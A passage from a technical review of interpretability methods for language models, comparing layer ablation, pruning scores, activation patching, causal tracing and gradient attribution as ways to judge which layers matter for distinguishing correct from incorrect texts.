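The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. It is negative because removing layers with higher scores tends to reduce accuracy more. Squaring the correlations shows that the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in damage. The comparison excludes the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important and have extreme values. Including them would probably strengthen the correlations, but people pruning a model rarely need help judging those layers.

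The score also gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Random guessing would be wrong 96.4% of the time, so the score did only slightly better than chance by this standard. The standard is strict, because a rank must be exactly right among 28 layers, and removing different middle layers often does almost equal damage. By the paper's looser criterion, 53.6% of the ranks were substantially wrong.

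Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case where the cosine score fails to predict the damage. Its score is very low, but removing the layer reduced accuracy by 66% on average and brought it down to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

He and colleagues had earlier concluded from cosine scores that the same layers matter for nearly every task. The accuracy measurements contradict this. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered its accuracy by about 41% on mathematical instructions but only about 1% on programming instructions. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised its mathematical accuracy by about 25% and lowered its programming accuracy by about 6%. Noise is unlikely to explain differences of 40 points, because the damage pattern in Llama 3 8B changed little when more than about 500 examples were used. Noise could still account for some of the variation, since accuracy on a limited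 set of questions fluctuates more than a cosine averaged over many thousands of tokens.

Nobody measured δ in these experiments, so their correlations and error rates do not apply to it. δ might predict damage better or worse. The same reason for caution still applies, because we cannot tell from the size of a change in direction what later layers do with it.

### Pruning with each score

Pruning tests the scores by their consequences. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B, one component at a time, and recalculated the scores after each removal. They compared their accuracy score with the cosine score, with a Taylor score, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removal, and with several other methods. The table gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks, where the intact model reaches 70.0%:

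| Score | Calibrated on each benchmark separately | Calibrated on a mix of all eight | Calibrated on web text | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 65.0% | 50.2% | 4.6 hours |
| Cosine | 59.5% | 60.1% | 59.7% | 8.6 minutes |
| Taylor | 52.4% | 56.1% | 56.2% | 10.4 hours |

The accuracy score works best when the calibration texts resemble the tasks the pruned model will be used for. It has an advantage there because it selects layers by almost the same quantity that the benchmarks measure.

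With web text for calibration, the order reverses, and pruning with the cosine score gives an average more than nine points higher. That average stays near 60% whatever the calibration texts are. Calibrating the accuracy score on a single benchmark gave averages between 56% and 63%, depending on the benchmark. Someone who doesn't know how people will use a pruned model might therefore reasonably choose the cosine score. It is also about 30 times as fast, which matters more for larger models. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with their method would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two high-end GPUs.

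Fine-tuning the pruned models on each benchmark's training questions removed most of the remaining difference, raising the average to 73.2% for the accuracy score and 72.6% for the cosine score. With half of the model gone, the gap after retraining was larger, at 60.9% against 53.6%. Removing a quarter of the model by choosing layers at random gave an average of only 62.7%, so the cosine score clearly contains useful information, although the paper describes random choice as competitive at this level. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best stage of training by its test results.

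The choice of score can also change conclusions about how models work. Gromov and colleagues pruned by cosine similarity and found that accuracy on reasoning tasks fell immediately, which suggested that such tasks need nearly every layer. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B by accuracy instead, and the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, one of those tasks, with 22% of its layers removed. This means the early drop that Gromov and colleagues found came at least partly from removing the wrong layers.

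### Other measures of change

The cosine ignores changes in a vector's length, so a measure that includes them might predict damage better. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested such a measure on two small hybrid models, which combine attention with mechanisms that use less computation to pass information between tokens. For each layer, they computed the norm change, |h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)| / |h(ℓ)|, and compared it with the accuracy lost on two benchmarks when they removed a component of that layer.

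The correlation was 0.55 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.27 in Falcon-H1-0.5B. The Qwen figure may depend heavily on layer 0. Its norm change of 1.98 was far above any other layer's, and removing it did the second-largest damage. Each Falcon layer contributes two points with the same norm change, one for each of its two parallel mechanisms, so the usual significance test overstates the evidence.

They also tried the logit lens, which converts hidden states in the middle of a network directly into predictions for the next token, and measured how much these predictions changed when a component was missing. The size of the change did not predict the damage to accuracy (correlations of −0.07 and −0.01), even though it seems closer to what the model does than a distance between vectors. In Falcon, removing late layers changed these predictions the most, but removing early layers did most of the damage to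 accuracy.

### Layers that matter for mathematics

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing Rao's ranking by removing layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, they set all the weights of one layer at a time to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then had the models solve mathematics problems and answer trivia questions. They tested the base version of each model and three further-trained versions, including the Instruct version of Llama that Rao used.

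A few layers stood out on mathematics. Removing layer 15 or 18 from Llama, or layer 23 from Qwen, reduced accuracy by 60% to 80%. On trivia, the largest drops were 10% to 30%, and no middle layer stood out. The critical layers were largely the same in all four versions of each model, which suggests that they became critical before instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

Rao's δ puts layer 15 of Llama in 18th place out of 32 and layer 18 in 15th. Both fall outside his ten task-sensitive layers, so someone who used that list to decide which layers to protect would miss them. The comparison is indirect, because Rao only ran his model on finished texts, a third of them mathematical, while Nepal and colleagues had models write solutions. The two papers may also number the layers differently, but a shift by one would not bring either layer into the top ten.

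The models without a critical layer still wrote fluently. Asked how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes, Llama without layer 15 set up the calculation correctly but computed 20/8 as 4, then converted 480 minutes into 96 hours. Qwen without layer 23 made a similar mistake in a well-organised solution. These two examples suggest, but can't establish, that removing these layers damaged arithmetic more than language.

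Removing only part of a layer showed more precisely where the damage came from. In the Instruct version of Llama, the damage at layer 18 came almost entirely from removing the feed-forward network, while at layer 15 attention and the feed-forward network both contributed.

Nepal and colleagues also looked for a geometric sign of the critical layers. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt into clusters by their hidden states and checked how far the clusters at each layer differed from those at the first layer. On mathematics, the clusters changed most around the critical layers, between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, while on trivia they hardly changed. They used a single prompt for each kind of task and call the analysis exploratory, but it suggests that changes in how tokens relate to each other may be more informative than how far an average state moves.

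### The scoring method changes the answer

The layers that seem to matter depend on how researchers score the answers, even when the model and questions stay the same. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Only the earliest layers mattered when answers were scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to each option. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and late layers also substantially hurt performance.

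Comparing the probabilities of given options is an easier test than writing an answer. The correct option only has to remain the most probable, so a model can become much less confident without changing its score. To write an answer, the model has to produce a series of suitable tokens. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small disturbance can grow.

This complicates Song and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge and retrieval depend on early layers and reasoning on later ones. They scored their retrieval and common-sense tasks by probability, but had the models write out solutions to GSM8K, their main reasoning test. The difference between tasks could therefore come partly from the scoring methods. On MathQA, a mathematics test that they scored by probability, removing any one layer lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the measure. The contrast Nepal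 and colleagues found between mathematics and trivia questions is more convincing on this point, because their models generated the answers to both.

Song and colleagues also report that distillation, which here means training on a stronger model's solutions, spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers. Their evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B is modest. The distilled version was slightly more robust to losing late layers but was still vulnerable to losing early and middle ones. This is compatible with Nepal and colleagues' finding that the critical layers were stable in a distilled Llama.

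The pruning results above have the same weakness. Hinostroza and colleagues scored all eight benchmarks by probability, so their pruned models may have lost more of their ability to write answers than the averages suggest.

### States the model never meets

Removing a layer gives the layers after it inputs unlike those they were trained on. The model may then perform poorly because those layers handle unfamiliar inputs badly, even if the removed layer did nothing essential for the task.

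Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how this happens with single neurons. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 when a model reads a true statement and 4 when it reads the false counterpart, with a neutral value of 5. Setting the neuron to 0 moves it three times as far from 6 as swapping in the false statement's value would. An experimenter who sets it to 0 to delete the signal therefore makes both statements produce a stronger "false" signal than the false statement normally does.

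Mean replacement is closer to neutral on average, but it can still be far from neutral for individual pairs. If the average over all statements is 5.5, this neuron keeps half of its "true" signal. With resampling, the result depends on which text supplies the value. None of these methods lets the experimenter set the size of the disturbance.

Layers can also be made less precise instead of being removed, which disturbs the model less. Shao and colleagues stored the weights of one group of layers at a time in 4 bits and measured the loss in accuracy. On a logic test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 42.4% with its active middle layers compressed and 45.0% with its idle layers compressed. Compression keeps the hidden states close to normal, but its effects are small. The 2.6-point gap is less than twice the standard deviation between repeated runs, and the active group was also large, with 18 of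 the 32 layers.

### Compensation by later layers

Removing a layer can also make it look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model led another layer to partly compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts.

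Some compensation needs no special mechanism, because the final normalisation scales every state to a standard length. If a missing component shortens a state from 10 to 8, normalisation enlarges everything left by a quarter. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirmed this effect in a small Pythia model, using an attention head in the last layer, where only normalisation could compensate. It also found self-repair too noisy to summarise in a single number.

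The damage can also be smaller than the removed layer's contribution because a later layer was already offsetting part of it. Suppose layer 10 adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and this causes layer 20 to subtract 1. Removing layer 10 takes away the 4 and also stops layer 20 from subtracting 1, so the score falls by only 3. This makes it look as if layer 20 repaired part of the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues found this pattern in four models that judged statements true or false. They used between 478 and 598 pairs per model, and the statements in each pair differed only in the fact asserted, much like Rao's factual pairs. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured how 81 later components responded. Of these, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a component that switches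 on only after damage should stay flat at first and then react. Of the 68, 52 had opposed the signal from the start. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. The result covers one task and only components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so other kinds of compensation may work differently.

The experiment also gives some support for comparing correct and incorrect texts. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed the decisive neurons because they separated true and false statements most sharply in undisturbed runs. But a neuron's value reflects a single component, whereas δ is cumulative. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decisive neuron is in the feed-forward network of layer 18, which may or may not be related to that network's role in mathematics in Llama 3.1.

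Layers depend on each other, so removing some changes the importance of others. For example, if two layers do the same job, removing either one may do no harm, but removing both may greatly reduce accuracy. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Mistral for mathematics, layer 17 became highly relevant after they removed some later layers. Layer 31 became less relevant after they removed layer 23, perhaps because it had been correcting errors from that layer. Accuracy was 22% when they removed the eight layers that initially looked least relevant, and 44% when they chose the layers one at a time, measuring relevance again after each removal.

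### Damage that is not specific to the task

Removing a layer can sharply reduce accuracy on a task even if the layer isn't specialised for it, because a long solution can fail at any step. Suppose removing a layer lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99% to 95%. The chance of answering a one-step trivia question correctly falls by four percentage points. A 20-step solution succeeds only if every step is right, so its chance of success falls from 82% to 36%. The layer would look critical for mathematics even though removing it harmed every step equally. This could explain part of the gap between mathematics and trivia in the results of Nepal and colleagues. It doesn't explain why removing layers 15 and 18 did so much more damage than removing their neighbours, unless removing those two also causes more errors per step on any task.

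Removing randomly chosen layers is a useful control. When Borobia and colleagues removed the six attention layers from the Qwen hybrid, its accuracy averaged 21.0% across five benchmarks. Removing six random layers gave 20.6%. Both scores were close to guessing, so they don't show whether removing the attention layers caused a specific loss or a general collapse.

Perplexity, which has no such floor, rose from 7.6 to 625 without the attention layers and to an average of 41,154 without six random layers. The paper suggests that removing the attention layers is less harmful than arbitrary removal, but the random average is that high because of one trial. That trial, one of five, removed layer 0 and reached 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Excluding it, removing the attention layers was more harmful than removing random ones. A random control therefore has to match the depth of the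 removed layers as well as their number.

For a question like Rao's, one should also measure something narrower than overall accuracy. One could give the model "Water freezes at", replace one layer's contribution with its average over similar prompts, and measure how much the model's preference for "0" over "4" shrinks. Repeating this with many facts and with digit-swap controls would show whether the model has lost its ability to tell correct facts from incorrect ones or is damaged more generally.

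## Swapping hidden states between the two inputs

Activation patching copies a hidden state from the run on one input into the run on the other and lets the later layers continue from there. This changes only what differs between the two inputs, whereas removing a layer takes away everything it contributes, much of which has nothing to do with the task. Patching works on the same minimal pairs as δ, but it measures how a difference affects the output rather than how large the difference is.

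### From two runs to a recovery score

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the advantage with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's hidden states encode that the text is in English, that it names a particular landmark and that it states a location. Copying states from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying them from an Italian translation changes only the language.

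Patching needs an output to measure, and Rao's sentences about water don't ask the model for anything. One remedy is to add a question, as in "Water freezes at 0°C. True or false?" A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The logit difference, LD, is then the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it so that results from different prompts are comparable:

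recovery = (LD of the patched run − LD of the wrong text) / (LD of the correct text − LD of the wrong text)

Suppose that LD is 3 for the sentence with 0°C and −1 for the one with 4°C, and that copying the digit's state after layer 16 from the correct run into the incorrect one raises LD to 1. The recovery is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so this one state restores half of the difference. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and 1 means it restored the correct run's LD. If LD is almost the same for both sentences, the denominator is close to zero and the result is unstable.

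### Restoring a correct state or inserting a wrong one

The example restores a correct state in the wrong run. Researchers can also insert a wrong state into the correct run and see whether the model still answers correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the first method tests whether the correct state is sufficient for the behaviour, while the second tests whether it is necessary, and that the results can differ completely.

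Suppose LD is 3 only if two components, A and B, both have their correct values, and −1 otherwise. Restoring A alone in the wrong run leaves LD at −1 because B is still wrong, but inserting a wrong A into the correct run lowers LD from 3 to −1. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A in the wrong run raises LD from −1 to 3, but inserting a wrong A into the correct run has no effect because B is still correct.

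Restoring states can also hide earlier steps. In an invented circuit from the same paper, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". When random words replace both words, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not. The neuron's correct output already includes the information the head copied, so an experimenter who only restores states would miss the head.

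### Why copying every token always gives 100 percent

The layers after any given layer compute the output only from that layer's hidden states. If one replaces the states of all tokens with those from the correct run, every later step is therefore the same as in the correct run, and the recovery is exactly 1. This is true at every layer, even in an untrained network with random weights, so the result can't reveal anything the model has learned.

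Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ran this experiment on a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They found about 100% recovery at every layer and called it consistent with a "highly distributed representation", but it is consistent with any representation, so it isn't evidence for a distributed one. Their patches of single attention heads are informative, and the results again depend heavily on the type of intervention. On one task, removing a particular head did the most damage at layer 0, while restoring it helped most at layer 6.

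*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also calls patching at all positions uninformative and patches one position instead. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related case to check its code. After the last layer, only the final token's state affects the next prediction, so copying that state must give a recovery of exactly 1, and it did.

Even for single tokens, some results are fixed in advance. In this table for the water question, only 0.5 and 0.4 are invented, and the rest follow from how a transformer works:

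| State copied from the correct run | Before layer 0 | After layer 16 | After layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| All tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Copying the digit's embedding is the same as changing the digit in the text. The last token is identical in both prompts, so copying its embedding changes nothing. After layer 31, no layer is left to carry information from the digit to the last token. We need an experiment only to find where between these endpoints the information moves.

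With a causal mask, two texts that differ only in their last token have identical hidden states at every earlier position, so copying the last token's state copies the entire difference between the runs. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) measured angles and ran patching on the same pairs, which he describes as 300 queries followed by either one correct or one incorrect token. The two runs diverged in angle through the middle layers, but patching gave an average recovery near 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and small, erratic values in Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2 1.6B, recovery was about 1 or higher from the first layer on. Marín excluded this model because he considers recovery at the first layer impossible, but full recovery there is inevitable for pairs like those he describes.

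However, his printed examples have whole sentences as answers. In his measurements, the hidden states of the two runs also point in the same direction at the embedding, which suggests that both texts end in the same token, such as a full stop. If so, the recovery from patching that token should start at 0 and approach 1 in the last layers, but none of the three models shows this. His result is therefore poor evidence that models process correctness over many layers.

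### What this implies for δ

δ also summarises the states of all tokens after a layer. In Rao's profile it is smallest at layer 1 and largest at layer 31, yet copying all the states would switch the model's answer completely at either layer. The tiny difference at layer 1 already contains everything the later layers need. The size of δ therefore can't measure how much of the eventual answer a layer's states determine.

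Patching results match a rising δ profile only at the last token, where recovery has to increase from 0 to 1 across the layers. At the edited token, recovery has to fall from 1 to 0 while δ rises. Patching at the edited token would therefore produce a negative relation between recovery and δ, like the one Labiosa and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B.

To find out which layer creates a difference, researchers can copy the layer's own update and leave the rest of the state alone:

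h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) from the wrong run + f(h(ℓ)) from the correct run

Suppose layer 10 checks the digit and adds 4 to LD in the correct run and 0 in the wrong run, while every other layer adds the same amount in both. Copying layer 10's update gives a recovery of 1, and copying any other layer's update gives 0. This patch inserts g(ℓ), the difference between what a layer adds in the two runs, so it tests whether a difference introduced at that layer affects the answer.

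*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. It copies hidden states from a run without that instruction into a run with it. Copying the full state at one position changed the word's probability by less than 0.01 in layers 0 to 17. When the model had obeyed the instruction, copying the full state at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.38. Copying only one layer's attention output never changed it by more than 0.10. The state at layer 27 therefore contains the effect of the instruction, but no single layer's attention output at that position accounts for it.

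### How information moves between tokens

Patching one position at a time shows at which layers information leaves that position. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tests a model that has to choose the right description, using prompts with the original names and prompts with the names swapped. Copying the states of the name tokens gave a recovery of 0.93 at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15. Recovery then fell to 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and zero at layer 24. Copying the markers, names and descriptions together kept recovery at 0.86 or more at every layer. This is roughly what we would expect, because these tokens are a large share of the prompt and copying the states of all tokens would reproduce the other run exactly.

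*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a similar transfer in a Llama model that adds days to a weekday. Patching the token for the starting day stopped working after layer 17, which suggests that an attention head in layer 18 copies the day to the last token. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, patching corrupted tokens at layer 0 of a small model had about 20 times the effect of patching clean ones. By the late layers, nearly all the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction.

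Rao's profile rises smoothly through these depths, with no sign of a transfer. Because δ averages over tokens, it need not change much when a difference moves from one token to another.

### Causal tracing and the choice of method

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching, which they called causal tracing, to study where a model recalls facts. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time.

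Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising. Their new finding was the strong effect at the subject's last token in the middle layers. This effect probably doesn't appear at the very start because many subjects have several tokens, and restoring one token's state is not enough until the model has combined the tokens.

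At this site, restoring the output of feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues then restored an early state but kept the later feed-forward networks at that token fixed at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept it. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

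Zhang and Nanda showed how much this result depends on the method. When they replaced the noise with a different subject, such as the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower, in 145 pairs of prompts, the peak around layer 16 no longer stood out. Across settings, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as those from swapping subjects.

Researchers suspect that noise disturbs the model in ways that ordinary text never does. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Restoring a few attention heads fully recovered the logit difference (a recovery of 1.04) when the corrupted prompt contained a swapped name, but the recovery was only 0.49 when it contained noise. Swapping words, as in a minimal pair, is therefore better where possible.

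The choice of metric also affects which token positions appear to matter most. With swapped subjects, patches at the subject's last token had 4.33 times the total effect of patches at its middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. When they used noise instead of swapped subjects and measured the logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger effect. Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run gives that answer a probability of 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03.

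Meng and colleagues restored the feed-forward networks of several neighbouring layers together. In Zhang and Nanda's test, restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers at once produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately, and restoring single layers produced only a weak peak. This evidence points more to a group of layers working together than to a particular layer. It does not settle whether those layers are also a good place to edit a fact.

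### Patching studies of correctness

Recent studies have applied these methods to errors like those in Rao's pairs. Bertolazzi and colleagues used a gradient-based estimate of patching to find the connections that small models use to detect arithmetic errors. They looked at each token position separately, which avoids the problem with swapping the whole state. Fewer than 0.1% of all connections were enough to reproduce the behaviour. Most of the relevant connections were in the middle layers at the position of the stated answer, and a smaller number were in higher layers at the end of the prompt. This pattern resembles the movement of information from an edited token to the last one, and it places the check well before the layers where δ is largest.

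*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* reports patching experiments on worked solutions with invalid reasoning but a valid answer, which models tend to accept. Inserting states from an invalid answer at a single layer of GPT-oss-20B often flipped the verdict. The paper attributes the high flip rates at early layers to the patch resembling a replacement of the token. But flip rates were also fairly high at the layers where a probe read validity best, so the information the probe reads does seem to affect the verdict here.

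Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, tested whether models favour a wrong answer before giving the right one, using 278 minimal pairs in which a small change, such as a negation, reverses the correct answer. He applied the logit lens at each layer and took the difference between the model's preferences on the two texts. In the middle layers of many models, this difference temporarily favoured the wrong answer.

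Deng then copied these states into a neutral prompt, and the model produced the wrong token. This test was useful because the logit lens alone was misleading. For Llama, the lens gave a lean of 0.72 towards the wrong answer, compared with 0.023 for the copied states. However, copying shows what a state does in a new context, which may differ from what the model was about to do in the original one. On the original prompts, the same states lead to the right answer in at least 97% of pairs, because later layers process them together with the states of the other tokens.

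Weakening the late layers gives better evidence that they correct an error. When Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on negation and similar pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. The failures were concentrated in the third of pairs with the strongest lean toward the wrong answer, where 11% flipped, compared with none in the third with the weakest. For sentences about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. In Llama they were 6.7% and 0%. Late layers therefore matter for correctness in some pairs, as Rao's interpretation of δ would suggest, but for most pairs the model still answers correctly without the layers where his δ is largest.

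Patching has also recovered right answers from failed reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies the states of individual tokens from a model's step-by-step solution into a prompt that asks for the answer alone. For almost every question, at least one patch produced the right answer, even when the written solution had ended in a wrong one. Trying many patches makes a lucky success likely. If each of 100 patches had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. But when the experimenters replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of those patches still worked, so most successes depended on what the states contained.

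*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) follows the same approach in late layers, and labels each state by whether copying it produces the right answer. Unlike Rao's labels, which describe the text, this label describes an effect on the model. But one of the layers it patches in Llama 3.1 8B is layer 31, apparently the last. Copying a state there makes the model write whatever token came next in the original solution, so a success at that layer may only mean that the answer came next.

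### When an angle controls the prediction

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested whether angles between hidden states affect what a model predicts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as "What month is two months from March?" At each layer, they took the difference between the average hidden states for two starting months and added it to the hidden state of the starting month's token. This changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers. Adding the difference between the average states for two answers to the last token's hidden state changed the answer mainly in the last third.

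They then changed only a state's direction, keeping its length the same. This still worked at the last token in the last third of the layers, but it failed for the starting month at every layer. Changing only the length failed everywhere. On ordinary text, the angles between different tokens' states also began to track differences in the model's predictions only in the last third of the layers. Straight-line distances showed no stable relation to those differences.

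This study is the best available support for measuring angles in late layers. The last third of Llama's 32 layers starts at about layer 21, close to the start of Rao's group of layers 23 to 31. But the study's angles reflect what the model will write next, so any edit that changes the next word can change them, even if it doesn't introduce an error. The angles are also measured on single tokens, while δ compares averages.

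The results for early layers suggest that δ is not a reliable guide to where to intervene, since interventions on the starting month were effective at depths where Rao's distances are tiny. It is harder to explain why changing only the direction of the hidden state failed there. At the embedding, every "March" has the same vector, so giving it the direction of "June" should be almost the same as replacing the word. The vectors would differ only in length, and normalisation removes that difference before the first layer processes the state. The claim that early angles do not affect predictions therefore needs to be replicated.

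### Backup pathways and the choice of pair

A model may have several ways to reach the same answer, and patching one site at a time can miss this. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied this problem in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let the states of the name pass through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with states from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the skipped layers.

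In the paper's illustration, the name's state can go directly from the embedding to layer 4, and from there to layer 8. For most facts, the necessary layers were not adjacent, and at least one other set of layers, usually deeper and longer, could serve the same function. The layers identified for a fact would therefore depend on which route the experiment left open.

Later components can compensate for an inserted wrong state, just as they can for a removed layer. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a component that normally adds 4 to the logit difference would appear to add only 1.2.

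Copying only part of a state brings a different risk, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an illusion. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first is 1 for correct texts and −1 for wrong ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but changing it would change the answer. Replacing the whole state (−1, 0) with (1, 0) has no effect on the answer. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the answer changes. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to represent correctness, when the answer changed only because patching made the second number nonzero. This is a reason to also patch the whole state for comparison when patching along a direction found by a probe.

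Every patching result also depends on the choice of pair. Copying the digit's state between the two water sentences transfers the digit along with anything the model has worked out about truth, so the confounds that affect δ affect patching too. The control pairs for δ can help here, since copying the digit's state from "Water freezes at 7°C" into "Water freezes at 4°C" should leave the verdict at "false". Copying states from a true sentence about something else, such as a capital city, would test whether the model's representation of truth carries over between facts. This test is informative only before the last few layers, where the final token's state may already encode the word "true".

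## Estimating importance from gradients

Activation patching takes a separate run for every state it swaps. Gradients can estimate the results of all those swaps at once, because they measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each hidden state. They can also show whether the output depends on the direction in which two states differ, while δ measures only how far apart the states are.

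### Distance without direction

Suppose a hidden state is (1, 10, 0) and the model's output is simply the first number.

| Change | New state | Cosine distance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 10, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Add 5 to the third number | (1, 10, 5) | 0.105 | 1 |
| Subtract 2 from the first number | (−1, 10, 0) | 0.020 | −1 |

Subtracting 2 from the first number reverses the output's sign. Adding 5 to the third number produces about five times the cosine distance but doesn't change the output.

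The gradient lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each number in the state. Here the gradient is (1, 0, 0). The dot product of a change with the gradient estimates its effect on the output, which is 0 for (0, 0, 5) and −2 for (−2, 0, 0). Both estimates are exact because this output depends linearly on the state.

The dot product equals the length of the change times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. δ does not measure that angle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient typically has an absolute value of about 1/64. A change that points along the gradient can therefore have the same estimated effect as a random change 64 times as long. Since δ grows with the square of the change's length, the two changes could differ in δ by a factor of about 4,000.

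### Four scores

Researchers compute several scores from gradients, and the scores don't all describe the same object. In this table, L is the model's loss and M is a chosen output, such as the logit difference between "true" and "false". A layer has weights W and hidden states h⁺ on the correct text and h⁻ on the incorrect text.

| Score | Formula | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | length of ∂L/∂W | Weights: how sharply the loss responds to small changes in them |
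| First-order Taylor score | size of Σ w × ∂L/∂w | Weights: the estimated change in loss from setting them to zero |
| Attribution patching | (h⁻ − h⁺) · ∂M/∂h, at h⁺ | States: the estimated effect of swapping in the incorrect text's state |
| Integrated gradients | (h⁻ − h⁺) · average of ∂M/∂h between h⁺ and h⁻ | States: the same effect, using gradients along the whole path |

Attribution patching and integrated gradients can also score a layer's update by using g(ℓ), the difference between what the layer adds in the two runs, instead of the difference between the accumulated states. The Taylor score can estimate the effect of bypassing a layer by using the layer's whole update in place of its weights.

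The gradient norm doesn't depend on the second text. In the example above, the norm of the gradient with respect to the state is 1 whichever number changes, so it doesn't distinguish the harmless change from the one that reverses the output.

The Taylor score gives the right result for the three-layer network in which the layer with the lowest input-output score decided the answer. If the output is the first number minus the second, the gradient after layer 1 is 101 for the first number, because layer 2 multiplies that number by 101. Layer 1 adds 1 to the number, so the score predicts, exactly correctly, that removing layer 1 lowers the output by 101. Layer 0 adds 100 to a number the output never uses, so the score predicts that removing it does not change the output. But trained models are not linear, and removing a whole layer is a large change, which may be why the Taylor score did worse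 than the cosine score in pruning Llama 3 8B.

### Where a local slope misleads

Attribution patching can wrongly predict no change when the function is flat at the starting point, a problem researchers call saturation. For example, f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x up to 1 and is flat from there on. Moving from x = 2 to x = 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, but the slope at x = 2 is 0, so attribution patching predicts no change.

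Integrated gradients solve the problem by averaging the slope over the whole path. The slope is 0 as x falls from 2 to 1, and 1 as x falls from 1 to 0, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the change in x gives ½ × (−2) = −1, the true change. With five evenly spaced points (2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4), the average slope is 2/5 and the estimate is −0.8.

The error also depends on the starting point. At x = 0 the slope is 1, so the local estimate for moving up to 2 is +2, but f rises by only 1. Running attribution patching once from the correct text and once from the incorrect one therefore tests the estimates with little compute. If the two estimates differ in more than sign, at least one is wrong.

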